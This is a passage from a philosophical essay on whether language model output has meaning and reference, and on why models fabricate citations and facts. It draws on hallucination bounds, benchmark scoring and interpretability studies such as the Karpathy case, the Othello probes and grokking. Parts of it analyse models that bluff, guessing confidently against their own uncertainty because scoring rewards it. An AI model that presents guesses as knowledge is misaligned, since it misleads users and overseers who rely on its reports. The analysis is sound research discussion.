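For the first premise, suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she has seen an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they will naturally take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she said something false, because she meant the animal. If they are right, her intention settles what "bat" means here, even if the most sensible interpretation is different.

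Many other sentences also leave something open. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. Whether Malik is "quite tall" depends on whether we compare him with other five-year-olds or with everybody. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. Any set of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so a speaker must somehow pick out one set of conventions.

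They say Sita needs only an implicit intention, which she has if her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat". She doesn't have to think about conventions whenever she speaks. They deny that a language model has even an implicit intention, because it splits text into tokens that often don't match words, is trained only to predict tokens, and gives "bat" the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.

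To explain why machine text seems meaningful, Hattiangadi and Schoubye borrow Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like writing. A passer-by may read the trail as a sentence while knowing that no one wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning and think it can be useful. If we ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers that a bat can, we learn something by pretending that it meant the animal by "bat".

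### Does "bat" always get the same vector?

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all chatbots, starts with the same vector every time it reads "bat". In each layer, a step called attention then mixes in information from earlier words. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, one for animals and one for sport, with "bat" at (1, 1), "cave" at (3, 0) and "umpire" at (0, 3). If a layer adds half the vector of one earlier word to "bat", then "bat" becomes (2.5, 1) after "cave" and (1, 2.5) after "umpire". Real models have dozens of layers, and they learn during training how much to take from each word.

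When a model writes "bat", it chooses the word from a state computed from all the text so far, including any question about flying mammals, rather than from the word's fixed vector. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim therefore applies to the first step of processing but not to the states that produce the output. They also suggest that if a famous boxer named Muhammad dominates the training text, a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. The same answer applies here, because the model can use the surrounding words to distinguish a bank's customer from a boxer.

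This shows that a model can treat the two kinds of bat differently, but the difference inside the model might only be between two ways of using a word, not between animals and sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that any set of vectors has many possible interpretations, and to answer that we need a theory of grounding such as those in the previous section. Sometimes nothing in the model may settle which kind of bat is meant. If it opens a story with "A bat is stuck in the window", the kind of bat might not be settled until the next sentence. The first sentence would be ambiguous until then, which is a much smaller problem than being meaningless.

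Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful, because a photocopier preserves the meaning of the original. They deny that a language model does the same. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same parameters and write the same sentences. They conclude that the model responds to statistics and not to intelligibility. But speakers of English* would understand their own texts and presumably the model's too, so intelligibility would still pass from input to output. A photocopier would also treat a page of English* the same way as a page of English, and its copies would still mean what the originals meant.

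### Peano and the history of a word

Externalists in the philosophy of language hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024. In their example, Luke first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article, which wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so he refers to Peano without knowing anything true about him. He can do this because the name has a history that leads back to the man. The words in a model's training text have such histories too, so Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the model's words may also refer.

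Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Luke must at least intend to use the name as the article did. Kripke required this because someone who hears the name "Napoleon" might give it to a pet aardvark, and their use of the name would then not refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, since most people couldn't tell you they had it. They add that they know of no clear argument that models lack it.

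In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) objects that a word's history is not enough to fix what it refers to. He starts from the idea that an explanation has to point to a difference. Paresis is a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and only about one in ten of them. If we ask why John got it when José and Maryan didn't, we can answer that only John had untreated syphilis. Similarly, the history of "water" explains why the word refers to H₂O and not to some similar liquid on another planet, because only H₂O was around when people used the word. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since oxygen was always present too.

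Ostertag questions whether we could rely on chemists to use "water" only for pure samples. They also ask for glasses of drinking water, and even in the laboratory what counts as water depends on the experiment. He accepts that a model's words would refer if models had the right intentions, or if reference didn't depend on deferring to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

The oxygen problem is serious for whoever first gives a word its meaning, but it seems less serious for those who learn the word later. A child who picks up "water" from her parents doesn't have to rule out oxygen, because earlier speakers have already settled that the word refers to the liquid. A model could benefit in the same way, provided it really takes the word over from earlier speakers.

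### What does it take to borrow a word?

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model can take over words from others without any intentions. He thinks Kripke required an intention only to ensure that a speaker keeps using a name as others did. People are free to change how they use a name, so they have to intend not to. Language models, Koch says, are built to use words as their training texts use them, which ensures the same continuity without an intention. Once someone has learned a name, they don't need a new intention each time they use it, as long as they don't intend to use it differently.

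But if a user asks a chatbot for a story about an aardvark called Napoleon, "Napoleon" in the story won't refer to the emperor. So a model's design doesn't guarantee that it will keep a name's usual reference. Something in the model has to distinguish the emperor from the aardvark, and whatever does so looks rather like the implicit intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say is missing. Koch's account also doesn't explain much about how a new name such as "Plim" refers, because it has no earlier use to continue. He allows that a model could in principle introduce a name by giving a description, and that its users could then adopt the name.

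Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks Koch's claim about design is needlessly controversial. Models learn words from statistics and can't use them in every way people do, such as to describe a beach ball in front of them as red. Green relies on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, an utterance that is sensitive to the grammar of its words. If Green said "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, the sentence would still mean in Swahili that the dog barks. Dust that settled into the same shapes would not contain any words. Since language models are clearly sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that their words have their usual linguistic meaning, even if the models mean nothing by them. Unlike an account based on names, this one also covers words like "not" and "if".

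Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that Green has misread him. He says he was describing what models are built to do with words, which they can do by quite different means from ours. He also argues that a phatic act requires the intention to speak a particular language, so someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't said "go". Nor can grammar connect a name to its bearer. If Koch says "Buguhajorishka" at random, he doesn't refer to a person who happens to have that name, any more than the model was talking about Thomas Harker the baker. Green's account seems stronger for ordinary words, whose conventional meanings a model can use, than for a name like "Plim", which has no conventional meaning and can't get its reference from a model's skill at grammar.

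### Meaning by design

The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model's sentences get their meaning from the people who design it. In its example, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank automatically sends each of them messages addressed to "Samuel". No employee is thinking of either man, but each message refers to only one of them because of what the bank and its customers set the system up to do. Similarly, a thermostat can display a true statement about the temperature without intending anything. On this view, a language model's sentences can be true or false because its designers intended it to give true and relevant answers.

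The essay denies that models borrow names from people in the way Koch describes. It claims that training treats online posts merely as data about word sequences, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books say. The evidence for this is thin. It comes largely from asking ChatGPT how it works, and ChatGPT's answers support both views. One describes the vector for "Botticelli" as inheriting its shape from how people have used the name, which sounds more like Koch's view.

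If a system's design gives its sentences meaning, new sentences can have meaning too, just as a thermometer's makers can give meaning to a reading that nobody foresaw. This account still faces Lederman and Mahowald's objection about two teams that build the same model for different purposes. It also implies that a fabrication is a failure to do what the designers intended. But unlike a broken thermometer that shows the wrong temperature, a language model that invents a journal article may be doing exactly what its training rewarded, even if its designers intended something else.

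## What is a language model doing when it makes something up?

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from 2024, to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is among the best known in deep learning, Karpathy's field, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it. When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, a member of their team, the model replied with an apology and a statement that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

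Statistics largely explains where the plausible wrong answer came from. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the model's internal workings to find out why it answered when it had declined for Batson.

### Errors from error-free text

When the same researchers ran Haiku as a plain text predictor on the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". The model had no information about any Michael Batkin. But in ordinary text, a sport nearly always follows "plays the sport of", so naming one at random fits the training text better than expressing doubt.

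Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that we should expect such errors even if everything in the training text is true. They compare writing statements with what looks like an easier job, sorting them. The sorting test mixes true statements from the training distribution with an equal share of plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test. We count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then

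error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually much smaller than |E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the training distribution. If nothing distinguishes true statements from false ones, the model may misclassify almost half of them, and doubling that gives an error rate close to 1.

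A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never write a falsehood, but it would match the training text very poorly, so its δ would be large. The first stage of training reduces δ, because a miscalibrated model could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. Errors of this kind therefore result from doing the training task well.

### Birthdays that appear only once

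Birthdays are the clearest case because no pattern connects them to anything else about a person. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Suppose a training text states 100 million birthdays, and 20 million of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. Kalai and colleagues call this share, 20%, the singleton rate. They use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about a fifth. By the same reasoning, about 20% of further birthday questions of the same sort will be about people whose birthday isn't in the text. A calibrated model that spreads its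 guesses evenly over 365 days will get 364 out of 365 of those wrong, so it errs on 19.9% of all the questions (0.2 × 364/365).

The theorem guarantees slightly less. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and N the number of training examples. With |E| = 364 wrong dates and N = 100 million, this gives 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% for a calibrated model. With only a million examples and the same singleton rate, it gives about 8%. The birthdays that appear once aren't the ones the model has to invent. They only indicate how many others it never saw.

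Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), using references to non-existent articles as an example of the problem. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of their result is uninformative once the training text is too large compared with the number of plausible statements it leaves out. Another form avoids this but requires an extra assumption about how probable the unseen statements are. The bounds are therefore best read mainly as an explanation of why some kinds of fact are riskier than others, and less as forecasts for any particular chatbot.

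Paper titles are less arbitrary than birthdays. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and got "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". All three are wrong, but they suit a computer scientist with his interests. A pattern can narrow down the possible titles without identifying the real one, which is why invented references are so convincing.

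Some errors have other causes. A model may repeat mistakes in its training text, or it may be too limited for the task. For example, a program that predicts each word from the previous two can't use a "she" or "he" earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If both are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

### Why guessing pays

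Fabrication is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues note that a system with a database of answers and a calculator, which responded "I don't know" to everything else, would never make anything up. Developers could train a chatbot to behave more like that after the first stage, and to some extent they do. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers don't go further partly because of how the field scores models.

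Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under this rule, a blind guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. A model whose makers want it to top the rankings should therefore answer every question, like a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

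They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is three points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. With an 80% chance, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

### How often do the models of 2026 make things up?

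Two models with almost the same overall score can behave very differently. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a September report from a company that compares AI models, gives results on a test of factual recall in many fields. It reports how many questions each model answered correctly, and what share of the remainder it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. The rest of this table follows from those figures:

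| Out of 100 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 63 |
| Wrong | 7 or 8 | 19 |
| Declined or partly answered | 42 or 43 | 18 |
| Score with no penalty | 50 | 63 |
| Score with a one-point penalty | 42 | 43 |
| Score with a three-point penalty | about 27 | about 5 |

Astra knows more, but it also guesses more. Which model looks better depends on the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues would expect.

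The newest figures, as of December 2026, come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' harder revision of the test, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so a model with a 4% rate that got 50 of 100 questions right would give only two wrong answers. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is third, at 8%, which suggests that a model can have a low rate without knowing much. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets the most questions right, 79%. Its net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, is 67, which implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of those it doesn't get right.

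Even so, models have improved quickly. When the original test came out, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. These tests measure fabrication only approximately. A model that repeats a mistake from its training text counts as hallucinating, even though it has some support for its answer, and a lucky guess counts as knowledge.

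Fabrications also cause more trouble than before. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had found AI-fabricated citations in 1,598 American court cases by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. That number depends on how many lawyers use chatbots and how many judges check citations, as well as how often the models invent cases.

### A default refusal and a familiar name

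To see why Haiku answered the question about Karpathy, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement for part of the network out of 30 million "features". Each feature is a unit that becomes active for something people can often recognise, such as a place or a kind of request. They then traced how the features influenced each other and checked the result by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

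Some of the features they found push the model toward saying that it can't answer, and these become active whenever a user asks the chatbot a question, whatever the topic. Other features respond to unfamiliar names and strengthen the refusal. When a name is familiar, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress both groups. Michael Jordan's name activates them strongly, so the model says he plays basketball. Because Michael Batkin's name doesn't, the chatbot declines to name a sport, although the same network had offered pickleball when it was only continuing a text.

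Karpathy's name activated several of the features for known names and answers, less strongly than Jordan's did but enough to suppress the refusal. Once the model had begun an answer, it had to give a title, and a famous deep learning paper was a reasonable guess. The experiments explain why the model answered at all, but they provide less evidence about why it picked that paper.

The researchers activated the "known answer" features and got Haiku to name seemingly random sports for Batkin, including chess, and to invent a paper for Batson. When they weakened the same features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". When they weakened them enough for Karpathy, it refused to answer. But activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and the researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal strength to see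 an effect. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Other work supports the main finding. In English-language tests on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, Ferrando (2024) and three co-authors had already found states that show whether the model recognises a person or a film, and had used them to make it refuse questions about things it knew. A later forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, found features that the model shares across languages. The model wrongly associated the Eiffel Tower with Dubai in Arabic, but changing the features still affected its answers in the same way.

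### Does the model register its own ignorance?

Ferrando and co-authors suggest that such states give a model a kind of self-knowledge. This is partly right, because a state inside the model varies with what it can recall and helps determine whether it answers. But recognising a name isn't the same as knowing the answer. Haiku recognised Karpathy but couldn't name one of his papers, and Gemma's recognition stayed active despite its error about the Eiffel Tower. A model can therefore attempt an answer because a name is familiar, even when it doesn't know the answer.

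Someone could test whether a model responds to familiar names or to whether it has an answer by asking obscure questions about famous people and easy ones about unknown people. A mechanism that responded only to names would let the model invent the maiden name of Michael Jordan's great-grandmother but make it refuse to say whether Michael Batkin has a liver. If the model declined the first question and answered the second, it would be responding to whether it had an answer. Kalai and colleagues mention earlier studies in which a model's internal activity and its replies to questions about its own confidence both helped predict whether it was right, so it probably has more information to use than whether a name is familiar.

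On theories such as Millikan's, what a state represents also depends on what it is for. If training rewarded Haiku for declining when it had no answer, its "can't answer" features may have the function of indicating that it has none. In the Karpathy case, they would then have misrepresented what the model knew. But their function may only be to indicate an unfamiliar name, in which case they were right about Karpathy, whose name was familiar. The magnets in Dretske's bacteria raise the same ambiguity. Either way, the model can register a gap in its knowledge without being conscious of it, much as a library catalogue can return "no match", although the catalogue, unlike the model, checks for the exact item requested.

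### Assertion and lying

In "The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse" (1975), Searle held that someone who asserts something commits themselves to its truth, must be able to give evidence for it, and expresses a belief in it. Haiku's answer about Karpathy has the form of an assertion. Haiku had no real evidence for the authorship, but people often assert things on bad evidence. Belief is the harder condition to meet. DeepSeek-V3 can't have believed all three birthdays it gave, and nothing suggests that it believed any of them. An interpretationist would want to know whether Haiku kept naming the ImageNet paper on repeated tries and went on to treat Karpathy as its author. If so, we could fairly say that Haiku had a false belief.

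Commitment is easier to find among the people around the model. anotherpanacea's *Denotation Without Answerability* discusses "Matter of Bourguignon", a non-existent case that a lawyer named Lee cited in a brief. It argues that Lee was answerable for the claim because lawyers have a duty to find and read the cases they cite, whereas a chatbot doesn't belong to the profession. A company can be answerable too. According to Voss, a Munich court ruled in May 2026 that the summaries Google's search engine generates are Google's "own statement", though presumably no one at Google had thought of the statement in question. So if an assertion only needs somebody to answer for it, people can be responsible for one whose content nobody had in mind. But many fabrications aren't assertions if an assertion needs a speaker who believes it.

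A lie usually requires the speaker to believe the statement is false and intend to deceive. Haiku might well list the ImageNet paper's real authors if asked, but that wouldn't make its wrong answer a lie, because people also fail to recall things they know. We would need evidence that the model was using the correct information when it gave the wrong answer, for example to make the false citation harder to detect. The features that Lindsey and colleagues found suggest a mistaken check instead. Models might lie on other occasions, but an invented reference by itself is poor evidence of lying.

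### Bullshit and bluffing

Harry Frankfurt thought that liars pay attention to the truth because they want to hide it, while bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply this idea to language models. They call bullshit soft if the speaker is merely indifferent to truth, and hard if the speaker also means to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They think ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and perhaps hard bullshit if it can have intentions.

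Hard bullshit requires a mind that can want to mislead, while soft bullshit seems to require very little. If indifference to truth is just the absence of concern for it, the word-pair program produces soft bullshit too. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) objects that human bullshitters understand the standard of truth they ignore and could speak truthfully if they wished. It claims that a language model has no concept of truth and so can't disregard it. On this view, a fabrication is even emptier than bullshit, because the model represents relations between words but no propositions that could be true or false.

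Both descriptions fit the pickleball answer better than they fit a chatbot of 2026. A speaker indifferent to the truth would answer as readily about Batkin as about Jordan, but the chatbot didn't. The low rates of the Gemini models would be hard to explain if nothing inside them varied with whether they had the right answer. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that raters reward only what looks true to them. But that concerns how the model became sensitive to whether it has the right answer, and an ability to decline can be useful whatever produced it.

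In the Karpathy case, the fabrication resembles an honest mistake, because the check itself seems to have failed and the model went ahead as it would when it has the relevant information. If scoring has taught a model to answer even when its internal signals show a low chance of being right, the model resembles a student bluffing in an exam. The two kinds of answer can read exactly the same, so researchers would have to measure how strong the signals of uncertainty were when the model answered to tell them apart.

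### Confabulation

A person who confabulates says false things to fill a gap in memory, with no intention to deceive and usually without noticing the gap. *Language Without Propositions* calls "hallucination" misleading partly because it suggests that the model perceives something, which "confabulation" doesn't. "Confabulation" also fits the Karpathy answer well, because the model filled a gap with something plausible, and the features that might have stopped it were too weak.

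People who confabulate generally believe what they say, so the term "confabulation" implies that a language model believes what it makes up. Giving three different birthdays is not enough evidence of that. The term also suggests damage to a system that used to work, whereas a language model guesses from the start and its developers add the tendency to decline later. Confabulation therefore describes how the failure looks, but it is only a partial analogy for how the failure happens.

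### Pretence and role play

Searle thought that a novelist pretends to make assertions. The conventions of fiction suspend the usual commitments, and readers know this, so nobody is deceived. He compared it with pretending to be Richard Nixon in a game of charades, rather than to get past the Secret Service. Both kinds of pretending require intentions, so a model without them can't pretend, even when a user has asked for a story. If a model does have intentions, an invented citation still isn't the charades kind of pretence, because the user hasn't agreed to any game. It would have to be pretence meant to deceive, and the evidence for that is no better than the evidence for lying.

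Kendall Walton's account, in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), requires far less of the producer. He holds that a work is fiction if it has the function of serving as a prop in a game of make-believe, as a tree stump serves as a bear in a children's game. He allowed that natural cracks in a rock might spell out a story and that people could use it as one. A model can therefore produce fiction without having a mind, provided its readers treat the text as make-believe. Lee and the court didn't treat "Matter of Bourguignon" that way, so on Walton's theory the citation wasn't fiction. But the theory reaches that result from how people used the citation, so it explains little about what the model was doing.

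"Role play with large language models" (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, describes a chatbot's answers as what a certain character would say. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions is supposed to have thought of an object. If the user regenerates its last answer, it may reveal a different object that also fits everything it has said. It played someone who had an object in mind, but it never settled on one. Role play describes the three birthdays well. It also fits the contrast between the text predictor that offered pickleball and the chatbot that declined, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as a difference between the base model and its "Assistant" character.

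Role play in this sense doesn't require an actor with beliefs behind the character. That makes the description easy for a model to meet, but it also limits what the description explains. If everything a chatbot writes is role play, its accurate answers are role play too. Since the character is supposed to be honest and careful, we would expect it to admit that it couldn't name a paper by Karpathy. To explain why it didn't, we still need the earlier account of the familiar name and the failed refusal.

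### The same sentence in a story

Suppose one user asks a model for a story about a tour guide and another asks who designed the bridge in their town. The model gives both the sentence "Thomas Harker designed the bridge in 1841", but no such architect ever lived. The words are the same, and Searle held that no feature of a text makes it fiction. Any difference between the two cases must therefore lie in the request, in how people take the answer, or in the model.

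The model does have access to the request. It may also have learned how people write about real and imaginary things. As anotherpanacea observes, texts associate Pegasus with mythology and racehorses with zoology. But no text associates Thomas Harker with anything, so only the context can show that he is a character.

A difference in context might affect only style. To find out whether it does more, we could add to both prompts the text of a plaque saying that Anna Reed designed the bridge. The factual answer should change to Reed, while the story may still name Harker. We could also ask each model where to read more about Harker. A model that had kept track of writing fiction should say that it made him up. The model that fabricated him in its factual answer might apologise or invent a biography.

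Researchers would need to compare the model's internal activity when it writes the story, when it fabricates, and when it recalls a designer it really remembers. If the fabrication resembled the recall, the model would have mistaken a guess for knowledge. If there were strong signals of uncertainty and it answered anyway, it would have been bluffing. If the fabrication resembled the story, the model would in effect have been writing fiction in reply to a factual question. The experiments on Karpathy favour the mistaken guess in that one case, but they included no requests for fiction.

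When a model only continues text, there may be no answer to whether it is presenting something as fact or as fiction. "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" could come from a newspaper or a novel, and a model that adds "pickleball" may not have settled which.

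## What happens inside a language model when it says something new?

Haiku's wrong answer about Karpathy read like any other answer. Researchers had to look at the network's internal activity to find that a familiar name had suppressed a refusal. Step 3 of the argument is that supplying content requires representing what the statement is about. This step needs the same kind of evidence, because two systems could write the same sentence when only one of them represents anything.

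### Reading a network and altering it

As a network processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called the network's activity. A probe is a small program trained to read one fact from this activity, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. Features are patterns in the activity, such as those for familiar names in Haiku. Researchers often find them by training a second network to rebuild the activity from a few patterns at a time. Steering is strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs, and circuit tracing is following how features affect one another between the prompt and the answer.

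Reading a model's internal states without changing them can mislead researchers about how it produces its output. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) imagine a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, though the model has no need to plan. A network can also contain information it never uses. The strongest experiments therefore change an internal state and check whether the output changes as predicted.

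### The Golden Gate Bridge

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic searched a middle layer of the chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet, using sets of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Anthropic reports that one feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures of the bridge. These inputs have no words in common, so the feature can't just be detecting the string "Golden Gate".

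*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers held Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude usually says that it has none, but this time it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and its cables. That answer may never have been given to that question before, but it consists of stock phrases about the bridge, which the model could have copied. The experiment shows only that the feature affects what the model writes, rather than merely accompanying talk of the bridge.

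*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the feature's name because the text usually isn't about the bridge when the feature is active. Beckmann and Queloz reply that only the bridge produces the feature's strongest activity, and that similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks may produce weaker activity. This raises Fodor's disjunction problem again, because we need a reason to say that the feature means the bridge and is sometimes wrong, rather than that it means "the bridge or something a bit like it" and is always right.

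### A board that the network never saw

Nobody can check everything Claude's training data contained about bridges, but researchers can control a network's training data much more strictly when it covers only a board game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on 20 million games of Othello, each written as a list of the squares where the players put their discs. The network's whole vocabulary was the names of 60 squares, and its training data included no description of the board, the two colours or the rules. In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps opposing discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so the list of moves doesn't directly show whose disc is on which square.

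The trained network's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it was copying, the researchers trained it again without the quarter of all possible games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. In games it had never seen, its top-ranked move was illegal just 0.02% of the time. The name of every square had appeared in the training data, but the network couldn't have copied from that data which squares were legal after those particular moves.

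Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, did badly. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work if they are trained to label pieces as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white.

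The researchers also altered the network's activity until a probe decoded a different state for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They counted every illegal move it predicted and every legal move it missed. Over 1,000 positions, it made 0.12 errors on average, whereas predictions unaffected by the change would have averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could have led to the altered board, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

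This rules out the possibility that the network contained information about the board but didn't use it. It also rules out the possibility that the network was relying on remembered positions, since no game had contained those impossible boards. Kenneth Li compares the network to a crow that hears two people calling out their moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. The players find seeds on its perch, laid out like their board. They move a few seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. The seeds no longer match the players' board, so if they represent it at all, they now misrepresent it.

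### From remembered sums to a general method

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a network that changed its way of answering during training. The network learned to add modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 = 126 comes out as 13. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

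The network had no answers to copy for the pairs it hadn't seen. It could have got some right by swapping the numbers, since 71 + 55 has the same answer as 55 + 71, but only about three in ten of the unseen pairs appeared in reverse order in the training set. The training sums didn't imply the remaining answers, because a vast number of rules fit those sums but give different answers for the unseen pairs, so the network went beyond the information it was given.

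It did so by treating numbers as positions on circles. For a sum *a* + *b*, each possible answer *c* gets a score that is roughly a weighted total of

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

for five values of *k*, where *k* is the number of full turns that 113 steps make around the circle. The network finds the angle of the sum by combining sines and cosines, using the rule cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. The right answer always brings the point back to where it started, where the cosine is 1. A circle with *k* = 1 would be a poor guide, since for 55 + 71 it would give the wrong answer 14 a score of 0.998. The network's five faster circles separate the answers clearly, here counting each circle equally:

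| Full turns (*k*) | Score for 13 | Score for 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 |

When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance, whereas removing everything else improved it slightly. The finished network's answers therefore can't have come from a store of remembered sums.

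They used similar removals to follow the change during training. The circle method developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on both the seen and the unseen pairs stayed flat. Performance on the unseen pairs jumped afterwards, as the network lost its remembered answers under a training rule that penalises large parameters. Block had argued that intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its replies. This network gave the same correct answers to the training pairs for thousands of passes while its method of producing them changed from recall to the circle method.

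### Texas and the rabbit

The Othello and addition networks are tiny, and each performs only one task. Lindsey and colleagues looked for comparable processes in Haiku, a chatbot in public use. When given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continued with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals and made "Austin" a more likely output.

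When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas wouldn't produce that answer, so Haiku can't have relied only on such a sentence, although the researchers did find a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route. "Austin" still isn't a novel statement in the strict sense, because it follows by deduction from two facts that the training text must have contained many times.

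A line of verse is a better example of something new. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. In a sample of 25 other poems, the researchers inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. Inserting "green" changed one line from "Nature's symphony, enchanting us all" to "And all the world is wet and green".

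Haiku may have seen the original couplets somewhere, but it is much less likely to have been reciting the lines it rewrote to fit a word chosen by the researchers. The experiment also shows that Haiku, unlike the word-pair program, sometimes takes account of where the sentence is going when it chooses a word. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the experiment doesn't show that Haiku always plans.

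### Results from 2026

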